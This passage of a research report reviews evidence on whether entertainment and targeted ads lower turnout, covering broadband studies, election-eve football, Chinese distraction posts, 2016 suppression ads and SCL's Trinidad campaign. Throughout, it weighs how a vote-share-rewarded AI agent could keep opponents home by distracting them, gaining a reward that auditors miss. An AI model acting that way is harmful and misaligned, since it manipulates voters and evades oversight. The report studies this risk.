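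Broadband probably hurt local newspapers. Regional weeklies sold about 65% fewer copies in 2011 than in 2001, and the researchers link part of the decline to broadband. Younger and less-educated people were also less likely than others to look for news online, so they had less to replace the newspapers with.

Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2013), in *Politics 2.0*, estimated broadband's effect on turnout using each Italian municipality's distance from the nearest major telephone exchange, which affected how soon it was worth connecting. In the parliamentary elections of 2006 and 2008, going from no broadband to full access lowered turnout by about 7 percentage points. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. A plain comparison gives a drop of 2 points, and the distance method gives almost 13 before adjusting for different trends in different kinds of towns. They found no effect in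 the quarter of municipalities with the most elderly people, who were presumably online the least.

Campante and colleagues calculate that broadband led about 18% of voters who had it at home to abstain, assuming it changed no one else's behaviour. That is several times the 3.3% needed for distraction to break even in the main example. But it is the effect of the whole internet over several years, and it had disappeared by the 2013 election.

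Poy and Schüller (2020) studied a later broadband programme in northern Italy, after social media had become common, and found that turnout in national elections rose. The table compares the main results.

| New medium | What people gave up | Effect on turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US television, 1940s–1960s | Newspapers and radio | Off-years: −2 points per decade | Gentzkow |
| Norwegian public television | Little political news | A modest rise | Sørensen |
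| Norwegian commercial cable | Political information | A fall in local elections | Ellingsen and Hernæs |
| Norwegian broadband | Very little | +1.3 points for full coverage | Ellingsen and colleagues |
| West German broadband | Television | −3.4 to −3.6 points for full coverage | Falck and colleagues |
| English broadband | Local newspapers | −0.21 points per point of take-up | Gavazza and colleagues |
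| Italian broadband, to 2008 | Unclear | −7 points for full access | Campante and colleagues |

None of these studies covers streaming or endless short videos on a phone. The German data come from years when the web was mostly linked pages, and Facebook became widespread in Norway only near the end of the rollout. The effect of a modern feed might be larger, because it holds attention better than those pages did. It might also be smaller, because the feed replaces media that already offered far more entertainment than a Norwegian or German household had in 2000.

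### Whose voters stayed home

Lower turnout raises a candidate's vote share only if turnout falls more among opponents' supporters than among the candidate's own, so it matters whose supporters broadband kept at home.

In Germany, Falck and colleagues found no kind of party that systematically gained or lost from broadband. They looked at established parties, small parties and fringe parties on both sides, and separately at governing parties and possible coalitions. In some comparisons, small parties gained about two points, but this did not hold up in the others.

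Such a study could easily miss a moderate imbalance in which party's voters stay home. Suppose that 70 in 100 eligible people vote, half of them for one party, and broadband keeps 3.5 of the 70 at home. If all 3.5 were that party's voters, its share would fall from 50% to 47.4%. The study would probably have detected a drop of that size, since the German estimates for established and small parties have a standard error of about one point in the main sample. But if only 60% of the missing voters were the party's and the rest were its rivals', its share would fall only to 49.5%, which the study could easily miss. For an agent working against that party, this would be a leakage of 0.4, and distraction would be worthwhile only if it took very few resources or was very effective.

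In the English study, each extra point of broadband cut turnout by 0.72% of its level in wards with fewer graduates, compared with 0.33% in wards with more. The figure was 0.65% in younger wards and 0.20% in older ones. These differences are significant only at the 10% level, and they are between wards rather than people, so the non-voters in a younger ward may not have been young.

If Baker's supporters were mostly young people without degrees, these results would suggest that Adams could gain from entertaining the whole town. He would not have to target anyone, because Baker's voters would be the ones most likely to drop out. Nothing so clear happened in England. The estimates for each party's share are close to zero or too noisy to interpret, although incumbents seem to have gained a little. (Gavazza and colleagues suggest that voters who follow less local news may never hear of the challenger.)

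People who stop voting may also lose out afterwards, as the theory of inattentive voters predicts. English councils spent and taxed less where broadband had spread further. The spending gap was largest for housing and social services, which less-educated people use more, but it was not significantly larger than the gap for education. These English findings are only correlations. Ellingsen and Hernæs found that Norwegian municipalities cut public spending after commercial television arrived and put a larger share of it into education.

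### A taste for entertainment

What people like to watch may be more useful to an agent than their party or age. Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, asked a representative sample of 2,358 US residents which kinds of programme they preferred. This preference predicted political knowledge and voting much better among people with cable television and internet access than among people with fewer choices. Those who liked news used the extra choice to get more of it and became more likely to vote, while those who preferred entertainment abandoned the news and became less likely to vote.

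Prior calls what the second group lost "by-product learning," and Falck and colleagues use the idea to explain their German results. People reading a newspaper or watching an evening of television come across politics while looking for something else. People who search for exactly what they want come across it less often, and an agent that arranges each viewer's feed can leave it out entirely.

Total turnout can hide opposite effects on news lovers and entertainment lovers, much as it could have hidden opposite effects in the Facebook experiment. If the effects on the two groups cancel out, a study that measures only total turnout, as most of the broadband studies do in their main results, would find no effect.

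An agent that runs a feed could use viewing histories, rather than a survey, to find the people who prefer entertainment. Distracting all of them would help Adams only if that preference is more common among Baker's supporters, because Adams would lose votes too. Many of these people had already drifted away from politics when Prior surveyed them, so some would not have voted anyway.

### When entertainment changes votes instead

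A candidate can gain from entertainment television even if turnout doesn't fall. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, spread across Italy in the early 1980s and at first showed almost nothing but entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access to it were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, when he first ran for office. The advantage lasted for five elections and was concentrated among the very young and the old, who watched the most.

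Mediaset's light entertainment did not promote a candidate in the early 1980s, so the researchers looked for long-term effects. People who had grown up with Mediaset did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less civically minded, which may have made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. On this account their preferences changed, which is conversion rather than demobilization. To show demobilization, an auditor would therefore need turnout records as well as a rising vote share among heavy viewers.

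It also took about ten years. An agent that trains on one election at a time could not connect the cartoons a child watched with that person's vote as an adult.

### Voters who came back

Only the Italian broadband study found a clear political pattern among the people who stopped voting. Between 2001 and 2008, as broadband spread, the mainstream centre-left and centre-right coalitions won a modestly larger share of votes cast, and parties outside them lost share. Campante and colleagues point out that this does not mean anyone switched to the mainstream. They also measured votes as a share of everyone eligible, and concluded that turnout fell because ideologically extreme voters stopped voting.

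The arithmetic is the same as in the little town. Suppose 30 people vote for Adams, 27 for Baker and 3 for an outsider, and then the outsider's voters all stop voting. Adams rises from 50% to 52.6% and Baker from 45% to 47.4%, though neither gains a vote. Of the effects in these studies, this one comes closest to a one-sided loss of voters that raised someone else's vote share.

Distraction was probably not the cause, though. Supporters of the outsider parties tended to be well informed and politically active, so Campante and colleagues doubt that entertainment had crowded out their political news. They think these voters were fed up with mainstream politics and found other ways to act on that online. Local protest groups that organized through the website Meetup formed earlier and grew faster in places with broadband. Turnout in the national referendums of 2009 and 2011, which had an anti-establishment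 flavour, was also higher in those places.

These groups grew into the Five-Star Movement, which first ran in a national election in 2013 and did better where broadband was more widespread. The published version of *Politics 2.0* (2018) describes the earlier fall in turnout as essentially reversed. The people who had stayed home were still interested in politics, and a new party that was good at using the internet reached them online. A Baker supporter who is only watching football may be harder to win back, since nobody has given him a grievance. But the mainstream coalitions that had gained from abstention in 2008 faced a new rival five years later, and an agent whose training ended on election night would have been rewarded for the gain without any penalty for the rival that followed.

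## Sport, breaking news and deliberate distraction by governments

Television and broadband changed people's habits over years, but an agent working on an election might have only a few weeks or a single evening. Sport offers natural experiments on that shorter timescale because leagues don't schedule games to help candidates.

### Football on the eve of an election

American general elections fall on a Tuesday, and the National Football League plays a nationally televised game on Monday nights. Potoski and Urbatsch studied how the appeal of these election-eve games affected turnout from 1970 to 2014, in a *Journal of Politics* article whose abstract appears on the Election Law Blog. They treated a game as more appealing if, for example, the match-up was prominent or competitive, or a team was local or high-scoring. When a game's appeal rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, turnout fell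 by 2 to 8 percentage points.

Their explanation, that a good game makes people's time more valuable and so leaves them less to spare for civic duties, corresponds to C in the calculus of voting. The finding is the most direct evidence so far that brief entertainment can lower turnout.

They looked at the quality of the game rather than the size of the audience, which helps because politics can also draw people away from football. Sports Business Daily's *Research and Ratings* (2016) describes an online poll of 2,106 fans in the last days before the 2016 election. About 51% were following the league less closely that season and 11% more closely, and politics appeared to be the biggest reason for losing interest. An exciting election could therefore both shrink the audience and raise turnout, even if football had no effect on voting.

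Good games might still have coincided with dull elections. Potoski and Urbatsch checked for this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. A game on Monday night can't change what people did earlier in the campaign, so if people had also been less politically active before good games, the likely cause would be the election rather than the football. They found no such pattern. The tests can't rule out causes that arise only at the last moment, such as bad weather on election day, which would lower turnout without affecting earlier activity.

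The effect was somewhat weaker among people with more interest in politics, as the calculus of voting would predict. A national broadcast would also have high leakage for a campaign, because it reaches supporters of both sides.

### Is the effect too large to believe?

There were only 23 general elections between 1970 and 2014, so comparing the best quarter of games with the worst leaves about six elections on each side. Suppose that, after allowing for the gap between presidential and midterm years, other causes move turnout by three points from one election to the next. The two groups would then have to differ by about 3.5 points for the difference to be twice its standard error. A study of that size would usually miss a true effect of one point, and would detect it only when chance made it look larger. Local teams allow some comparisons within a single election, but each game has only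 two teams.

The size of the audience is another reason to doubt the estimate. According to The New Republic's *The First Monday Night Football Before the First Tuesday in November*, the Monday games routinely drew more than 10 million viewers around the time of the 2012 election. About 220 million Americans were eligible to vote that year, so 2 points of turnout is 4.4 million people and 8 points is 17.6 million, probably more than the whole audience. Many viewers would also have watched a worse game, and some would never have voted. Audiences were larger when the games were on broadcast television, so the estimate is easier to believe for the earlier elections, but its upper end is still very hard to explain.

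It is also large compared with the effect of television, which Gentzkow estimates reduced turnout in off-year elections by about two points per decade. One good game would have to reduce turnout by at least that much.

A Monday night football game is over before most people can vote on Tuesday. Copus and Laqueur (2019), in *Entertainment as crime prevention*, found that crime in Chicago was about 15% lower while the city's team was playing on a Monday night than at the same time on other Mondays. During the Super Bowl it was about 25% lower, or roughly 60 fewer crimes. Televised sport evidently changes what people do while it is on, but the study found little sign of any change in the hours before or after a game, or on the following day. Some voters may spend Monday evening watching football instead of reading about the candidates, or leave an errand until Tuesday. If crime is any guide,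 though, most of the effect ends with the broadcast, so a distraction while the polls are open should matter more than one the night before.

In both 2008 and 2012, the presidential candidates appeared during the half-time broadcast, so a better game also exposed more people to a reminder of the next day's election. The game could lower turnout only if the distraction outweighed that reminder.

No other researchers seem to have reanalysed the Monday night result, although six more general elections have been held since 2014, including the November 2026 midterms. Early voting would provide a useful extra test. The game cannot affect ballots cast before Monday, so any fall in turnout it causes should appear only among people who vote on election day.

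### How a similar finding fared

Another claim about football and elections has had much more scrutiny. As LegBranch's *Two of my Favorite Things* (2010) recounts, Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported in 2010 that a local college team's win in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent party an extra 1.6 percentage points of the county's vote. For the 20 teams with the highest attendance, the figure was about 3 points. The proposed explanation was that winning puts people in a good mood and they credit whoever is in office.

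Fowler and Montagnes doubted that college football games influence elections, and worked out what else should be true if they did. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and where the incumbent is running again. Professional games should have a similar effect. They write in the Journal of Politics blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* that none of these predictions held up. In 2015 they concluded that the original finding was most likely a chance result.

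Gelman's *Are you ready for some smashmouth FOOTBALL?* quotes replies from both sides. Malhotra objected that professional teams play in large cities with plenty of other entertainment, whereas the college team is the main event in Norman, Oklahoma. Fowler answered that local television ratings suggest the opposite, and that Malhotra's explanation sounded invented after the fact. If Malhotra is right, one more attraction matters less to people who already have many, so an agent would find it harder to distract voters whose phones are full of them.

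Malhotra and Mo, with two new colleagues, later added new observations and reran the analysis on the pooled data. According to Fowler's own *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), the effect became weaker but mostly kept its direction. He and Montagnes think the new evidence should make people less confident in the effect, arguably less confident than before anyone had studied it. The other side's reply, *How should we think about replicating observational studies?*, concedes that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested but says the critics overstate their case. The two sides also disagree about method, including whether new data should count for more than the full sample.

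Gelman thinks the published estimates were probably too high and blames what he calls the garden of forking paths, the many reasonable ways to divide up the same data. In the Monday night study, four measures of a game's appeal, three measures of turnout and a choice between all elections and midterms alone would allow 24 tests, and about one of those would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Nothing suggests that Potoski and Urbatsch searched for a result this way, but researchers can choose an analysis that happens to produce one without trying the others. Until someone tests their finding on new elections, it is reasonable to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

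In the comments below Gelman's post, Malhotra adds that he and his colleagues also looked for effects on turnout and found none on average. This is weak evidence about distraction because they compared wins with losses, and a game takes up the same afternoon either way.

### Changing the subject in China

Governments sometimes distract people on purpose. Researchers have measured what governments posted, when they acted and what the news covered, but not turnout. Their work can therefore help show whether distraction shifts attention, but not whether it keeps anyone from voting.

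The largest known case of deliberate distraction by a government is in China, where officials write social media posts while posing as ordinary citizens. The writers are nicknamed the 50c party after their supposed fee per post, though *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents. Most journalists and academics had assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics. The study checked this using the leaked 2013 and 2014 emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts, and nearly all came from government offices claiming credit for completing their assignments.

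In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the whole archive was cheerleading, which included patriotic slogans, tributes to revolutionary martyrs and encouragement to work hard. They then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found a similar mix, with 64% cheerleading and about 8% argument or taunts.

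The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that drew attention to popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts of its own, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". More than 18,000 posts about heroes and martyrs appeared around the Qingming festival, a day for honouring the dead that has often drawn protests.

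King and colleagues conclude that the government tolerates complaints about its leaders but tries to stop discussions that could bring crowds onto the streets. Changing the subject may end a dispute that arguing would tend to prolong. Distracting potential protesters is close to demobilizing voters by distraction, because both groups have to leave home on a particular day. People may lose interest in going and still be just as angry with the government.

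King and colleagues only infer that the posts were meant to distract, though, and say they cannot measure how distracting they were. They consider whether the posts were just routine propaganda, but reply that most came in coordinated bursts around moments when protest was likely. That is persuasive for the Shanshan posts, but less so for bursts around party meetings and a new holiday for martyrs, when officials might post patriotic messages anyway.

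They scale up from Zhanggong to estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that other places produce such posts at about the same rate per internet user. Around 212 million of these would go to commercial sites, where they would make up about one in every 380 posts. (The article's figure of one in 178 seems to include the posts on government sites.) Posts at that average rate would hardly distract anyone, so it matters that they come in bursts.

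As far as King and colleagues could tell, people wrote all of these posts. A language model could now produce the same volume cheaply, and the operation would be no easier to detect. Nobody could have recognized a post praising martyrs as part of an operation by reading it, and the researchers needed the leak to learn what to look for. They then suspected any account that had responded to the local government's page and had ten or fewer followers. When they asked the owners of suspected accounts, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion, 59% of those who answered said yes, compared with 57% for known members of the operation and 19% for other users.

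### Waiting for a busy news day

A government can also act when the public is already distracted, without creating the distraction itself. Tony Blair's government in Britain kept a weekly diary, known as the Grid, of coming political, cultural and sporting events and planned its announcements around them.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, looked for this behaviour in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011. They measured daily news pressure, the number of minutes the evening news on three American networks gave to its top three stories unrelated to the conflict. Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely on the day before news pressure was high. Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

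Busy news days and military operations could have a common cause, such as a crisis elsewhere in the Middle East. Durante and Zhuravskaya therefore looked at predictable events unrelated to foreign affairs, such as major dates in the American political and sporting calendars. Israeli attacks were more likely around these events, but not around natural disasters, which fill the news without warning. The pattern was also absent for targeted killings, which are hard to postpone, and for operations with light weapons, which are less likely to kill civilians.

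The content of next-day coverage plausibly explains the focus on the following day. American networks were more likely to report an attack on the day it happened, but next-day reports more often included personal stories of civilian victims and interviews with their relatives. A government would probably most want to avoid these reports. The study measured the timing of attacks and the content of the news, but did not test whether American viewers thought differently as a result.

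In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (2019), Djourelova and Durante applied the same method to the executive orders that US presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. A president can sign such an order on any day without Congress's approval. The chance that the president would sign at least one on a typical day was 10%. An extra five minutes of news pressure on the following day raised that chance by 2.3 percentage points, but only when the other party controlled Congress and was likely to object. Again, the pattern held for predictable news but not for earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings.

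They also provide some evidence on why a president would do this. Under a hostile Congress, news coverage of executive orders was associated with lower approval ratings, and other big stories reduced that coverage. This links attention to opinion, but not to voting. Politicians may also behave differently when they get less attention. Djourelova and Durante cite two studies in which members of Congress sided more often with special interests against their constituents' preferences when non-political events dominated the news.

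Presidents and generals in these studies did not need to create a distraction, because they could act on a day that already had one. A campaign cannot move election day, so its agent would have to distract voters itself or rely on a sports fixture that happens to fall on that day.

### A president's tweets

Donald Trump could try to make news himself instead of waiting for a busy news day. In *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) studied his first two years in office, when Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. They counted mentions of Russia or Mueller in the *New York Times* and in ABC's evening news headlines, and compared the counts with how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", three of his favourite subjects.

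On days with more coverage of the investigation, Trump tweeted more about the other subjects, by about one extra keyword for every five ABC headlines. Each extra keyword was followed by about 0.4 fewer mentions of Russia or Mueller in the next day's *Times*. This second link is weaker, falling just short of the usual significance threshold for either outlet alone and passing it only when the two are averaged. Even if the link is causal, it shows a small change in the output of two newsrooms and doesn't show that any voter stayed home.

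Lewandowsky and colleagues used Brexit as a placebo, because it was constantly in the news and posed no threat to Trump. Neither link was statistically significant for Brexit. The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because the estimated increase in tweets per mention in the *Times* was larger for Brexit than for Mueller, at 0.028 against 0.012, and failed to reach significance only because it was so imprecise. In a broader and more convincing test, the researchers searched all of Trump's tweets for pairs of words that became more common with coverage of a topic and were followed by less of it. Such pairs were about 40 times as common for the Mueller investigation as for five harmless subjects, including gardening and skiing.

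The data cannot show whether Trump was following a strategy or acting on intuition, but he would not have needed a strategy. If tweeting about jobs tended to make an unpleasant story go away, he could have picked up the habit without working out why it helped, much as training can reinforce any behavior that raises an agent's score. Editors at the *Times* had publicly resisted pressure from the president, and Lewandowsky and colleagues think it unlikely that they chose to cover the investigation less.

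## Campaigns meant to keep opponents from voting

Some campaigns have wanted particular people to stay home on election day, whereas the governments in the previous section mostly wanted the public to overlook something. In one case, the 2016 US presidential election, researchers have linked the advertisements that individuals saw to official records of who voted.

### Six weeks of advertisements in 2016

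Kim and colleagues asked a panel of Americans to install a tool called EScope for the six weeks before the election. It detected ads like an ad blocker, but sent the researchers a copy of each one instead of hiding it. About 13,500 people used it, and 10,441 of them completed a survey about their background and politics. Two companies then matched participants to state voter files and returned their voting histories without names. This gave the team a record of who saw which ads without relying on Facebook, which had no public library of political ads at the time.

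The researchers identified 59,771 suppression advertisements using a dictionary of typical terms, and human coders checked the results. All the advertisements came from sponsors that had filed no reports with the federal authorities that oversee campaign spending. *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, an article by Barncard from Kim's university, reports that the most common type suggested that boycotting the election would send politicians the strongest message. But the count also includes the third-party promotions and same-side attacks mentioned earlier, so an attack on Hillary Clinton could count as suppression if a Democrat saw it and as ordinary campaigning if a Republican did.

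The advertisements went disproportionately to non-White people in battleground states who lived in counties where White people were a minority. Barncard reports that these users received four times as many ads as their White neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as White people in White-majority counties outside the battlegrounds. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for income, education and party, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

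Turnout was 65.89% among people who saw suppression advertisements and 67.75% among comparable people who did not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 3.2). If the advertisements caused the whole difference, their effect falls between the two thresholds in the main break-even example, 3.3% at equal cost and 0.33% at a tenth of the cost. But the advertisements mostly used discouragement, and how much of the difference can be attributed to them depends on how comparable the two groups were.

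### Making two groups comparable

Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing to make people who did not see the advertisements comparable to those who did. Suppose half of the people who saw the advertisements were non-White, compared with a quarter of those who did not. Counting each non-White person in the second group twice and each White person as two-thirds of a person would make both groups half non-White. Entropy balancing finds weights that do this for many characteristics at once, while keeping the weights as even as possible. The researchers balanced 35 characteristics, including race, income, party, candidate preference and past turnout. When they compared only people who were identical on all 35, the difference was larger, at 5.7 points. However, this approach discards everyone without an exact counterpart, which may leave too few people for a reliable estimate.

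Weights can correct only for what the researchers measured, and nobody had assigned the advertisements at random. Kim and colleagues point out that users choose which accounts to follow but not which advertisements they see. The sponsors, however, chose whom to target. Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio, in *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026), that the groups targeted "weaker links" in the Democratic Party, people who disliked its candidate or distrusted politics in general. Many such people would have stayed home even without the advertisements.

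The researchers calculated that no plausible unmeasured difference would explain their result. The result also held up in a placebo test on turnout in 2012, which advertisements from 2016 could not have affected. This test eases the concern that the advertisements reached people who seldom vote anyway. It is less reassuring about people who voted eagerly for Barack Obama in 2012 and felt lukewarm about Clinton four years later, since they would look like reliable voters in the 2012 records but still be obvious targets in 2016.

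A bigger concern is that the comparison group, people who saw no suppression advertisements, combines those who saw ordinary political advertisements with those who saw no political advertisements. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with each of these separately, the difference in turnout was no longer statistically significant. This does not refute the main result, because smaller groups give less precise estimates. But campaigns often aim ordinary advertisements at people they expect to vote, so part of the 1.86 points could reflect that audience's high turnout.

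The turnout figures are also partly estimates. Matching could confirm that a participant had voted, but a participant with no match might have stayed home or been recorded under a different address, so the researchers used a statistical model to fill in these cases. If matches failed more often among people who saw the advertisements, the advertisements could appear to have lowered turnout. EScope, a browser extension, presumably missed whatever people saw in Facebook's phone app. Some of the "unexposed" group may have seen the same messages there, which would make any real effect look smaller.

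### What the 14% compares

Besides the average effect, Kim and colleagues report a turnout gap of about 14% between two groups. The first is non-White people who saw the advertisements and lived in minority-White counties of battleground states. The second is White people who did not see them and lived in majority-White counties elsewhere. Because the groups also differ in race and location, the gap does not isolate the effect of the advertisements on the people they targeted most. Nationally, non-White turnout in 2016 was about 12 points below White turnout, so a gap of this size could appear without any advertising.

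| Who saw the advertisements | Compared with | Difference in turnout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | Similar unexposed people | −1.86 |
| People in battleground states | Similar unexposed people | −5.8 |
| Non-White people in battleground states | Similar unexposed people | −7.5 |
| Non-White people in minority-White counties | Similar unexposed people | −15 |
| Non-White people in minority-White counties of battleground states | Similar unexposed people | −17.3 |
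| Non-White people in minority-White counties of battleground states | Unexposed White people in majority-White counties elsewhere | −14.2 |

The estimated effect on the most targeted group is therefore 17.3 points, larger than the 14%. This is hard to believe because, if the last two rows are comparable, non-White people in those counties who did not see the advertisements voted at a rate about three points higher than White people in the rest of the country. Kim and colleagues suggest that local efforts to bring out non-White voters may have raised turnout in this group, but also report wide confidence intervals for some subgroups. A few unusually keen voters in a small comparison group could account for much of the 17 points.

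Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, put the usual effect in experiments on raising turnout at zero to four percentage points and call anything larger highly unusual. They describe two small experiments, with 88 and 214 people, in which asking people about being "a voter" rather than about voting seemed to raise turnout by 11 and 14 points. Three larger field experiments found approximately no effect. Discouraging people from voting may be easier than encouraging them, so the comparison isn't exact, but an advertisement that kept 17 in every hundred voters from voting would have a larger effect than almost anything campaigns have found to raise turnout.

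### The 4.7 million missing votes

Kim and colleagues convert their average effect into 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. They seem to assume that every adult in the country saw the advertisements, since 1.86% of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States is 4.65 million. If a quarter of adults saw them, the same effect would remove about 1.2 million votes. Kim and colleagues also compare their total with a Clinton lead of 4.9 million in the popular vote, but her lead was about 2.9 million. The national total is little help in working out who gained, because that depends on where the missing voters lived and whom they would have supported.

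No published critique of the study is known as of December 2026. Barncard's article opens with the claim that such messages can keep millions of people from casting ballots, but the paper describes the average effect as small and warns that causal inference from observational data is inherently limited. The study remains the best evidence that deliberate online suppression is associated with lower turnout, but it is weaker evidence that the suppression causes lower turnout.

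### When chance decides who sees the advertisements

Randomized experiments avoid the bias that arises when campaigns choose whom to target, but campaigns don't usually randomize suppression. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Kim and colleagues removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout. Most of the removed ads were presumably ordinary ones, which may lead some people to vote and discourage others.

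*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) is more useful here because it separates Biden supporters from Trump supporters. For eight months before the same election, a campaign showed advertisements for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump to a random subset of two million voters in five battleground states. These voters followed politics little or moderately, and the campaign thought it could persuade them. According to the summary in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (2025), which reruns the analysis with the original data and code, average turnout did not change, but Biden supporters became 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote and Trump supporters 0.3 points less likely.

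Total turnout could have hidden this pattern in the Facebook and television studies. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is real, ordinary persuasion demobilized a few opponents as a by-product, which the brief chatbot conversations in the 2024 experiment did not seem to do.

The programme cost $8.9 million, or at least $4.45 per person who saw the advertisements. With 0.3 Trump supporters per hundred staying home, that comes to about $1,500 for each one, compared with the break-even prices of $14 to $30 calculated earlier for distraction. Even after adding the value of the extra Biden voters, a campaign would not run such a programme for its effect on turnout.

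### Harmless posts from a Russian agency

The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked organization that posed online as American community groups, bought some of the suppression advertisements in the 2016 data. In *Beware*, Kim (2018) examined about 3,500 of its Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which the House Intelligence Committee had published that May. Many had nothing to do with politics and celebrated Black art, culture and beauty. One was about a world record for the largest afro.

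From February to July 2016, these apparently non-political advertisements outnumbered political ones by about two to one. Their number fell sharply after the primaries, and political advertisements took their place. Some of the groups that had posted about culture later attacked Clinton, promoted the Green Party's Jill Stein or told people not to vote. One group praised Black women on 1 November and, a week later on election day, called for a boycott.

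The Russian groups showed harmless content to one side's likely voters, much like the strategy in this report, but their timing doesn't fit distraction. They replaced much of their entertainment with politics as the election approached, whereas an agent trying to keep people busy would have shown more entertainment. Kim interprets the early posts as perhaps a way to find an audience and win its trust, which would make them preparation for discouraging people from voting. An auditor who looked only at the spring of 2016 would have seen friendly cultural pages and found nothing to object to.

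The advertisements prove that the campaign existed and give a fair idea of its aims, but they don't prove that it kept anyone from voting. Of 234 events that the agency promoted, 205 were aimed at non-White liberals or likely Clinton voters, which fits poorly with the idea that the agency only wanted to stir up both extremes. Promotions for those 205 events appeared on screens about 1.26 million times, including some showings after the election, in which about 137 million people voted. One of the memo's own examples of turnout suppression dates from 15 November, a week after the election.

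Kim and colleagues report that one study of the agency's unpaid Twitter posts found little evidence that contact with the accounts changed people's political attitudes, and that another found no evidence of changes in how people said they had voted. They object that these studies inferred exposure from whom people followed or interacted with, and that paid advertisements are more narrowly targeted than unpaid posts. Both objections are fair, but their own study pools the Russian advertisements with those of every other undisclosed sponsor, so the 1.86 points do not measure the Russian agency's own effect.

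### An audience called "Deterrence"

In 2020, reporters at Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database that Trump's campaign had used in 2016, with details of almost 200 million Americans. *Revealed* (Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues) describes how an algorithm sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight audiences. One was labelled "Deterrence", and the campaign's chief data scientist later described its members as people "that we hope don't show up to vote". The audience included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the population but 61% of it.

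The eight audiences are close to those a campaign would choose if it followed the theory of political machines. The Miami Herald's *How the Trump campaign used big data to deter Miami-Dade's Black communities* lists separate categories for committed Clinton supporters, those who might lose their motivation to vote, and those unlikely to vote anyway. A campaign gains nothing by keeping the last group home, and the first group would be hard to shift. The campaign also had one audience to persuade and another to bring to the polls. A human team had therefore used predictions of both preference and turnout to divide its opponents, much as an agent rewarded for vote share would need to.

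What these people saw is less certain. A campaign spokesman told the Herald that the story was nonsense and that every advertisement was meant to win Trump more supporters. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* reports that an aide who handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material. But Rabkin and colleagues saw a confidential document from Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that worked on the database, about a video in which Clinton refers to "super predators". The document described African Americans as a target and put spending in Georgia alone at $55,000. A senior campaign official also told Bloomberg about a "voter suppression operation" shortly before the election. Many of the Facebook advertisements disappeared once the campaign stopped paying for them, so no complete record exists.

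The known messages attacked Clinton. Some were accurate, while others were deceptive, such as a clip edited to suggest that Michelle Obama was criticizing her. None was meant to keep people from voting by occupying their time with something else.

To assess whether the deterrence worked, the Herald compared turnout in Miami-Dade County with turnout in 2012. It fell by 8.2 percentage points among Black voters the campaign had marked for deterrence and by 6.9 points among Black voters overall. The campaign had marked about half of the county's Black voters, so turnout among the other half must have fallen by about 5.6 points, 2.6 points less than among those marked.

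That gap could exist without any advertisements. If the algorithm worked, it picked people whose enthusiasm for Clinton was already weak, and their turnout should have fallen further than other people's. It may also have picked people partly because they had voted in 2012, and turnout among recent voters tends to fall. Across all races, turnout among marked voters dropped by only 1.4 points, so marked voters who were not Black voted at nearly the same rate as in 2012 or a higher one. Obama's absence from the ballot explains this pattern more simply than advertising does, unless the campaign showed its advertisements mainly to Black voters.

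Some of the people on the list were poor choices. Patricia Johnson of Opa-locka voted for Clinton and doesn't remember any negative advertisements on Facebook. Donald Green, a political scientist who has found that online political advertising has negligible effects, told the Herald that the idea of fantastically accurate targeting came from the people selling the databases.

### Crossed arms in Trinidad

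Six years earlier, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, ran a campaign in Trinidad and Tobago with the slogan "Do So". Delić and Bassant, in *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad*, describe posters of crossed black arms, along with graffiti and music videos. The gesture came from an elderly man who had crossed his arms to keep the prime minister off his property, and the campaign implied that young people should refuse to take part in politics. A former SCL employee said in a written statement that Jack Warner, a football official and opposition politician, had paid for the campaign. Leaked emails mention payments of $62,000 and $15,000. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *UNC's Do So drive uncovered* notes that Warner has consistently denied involvement.

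In a secret recording, Alexander Nix of SCL boasted about the plan. He said young people of African descent would follow the slogan and stay home, while those of Indian descent, whose community favoured SCL's client, would vote because their parents told them to. Sven Hughes, who designed the campaign, denies that race was a factor and says he wanted voters to feel able to stand up to the government. But SCL's polling report for the party stated that the campaign focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters.

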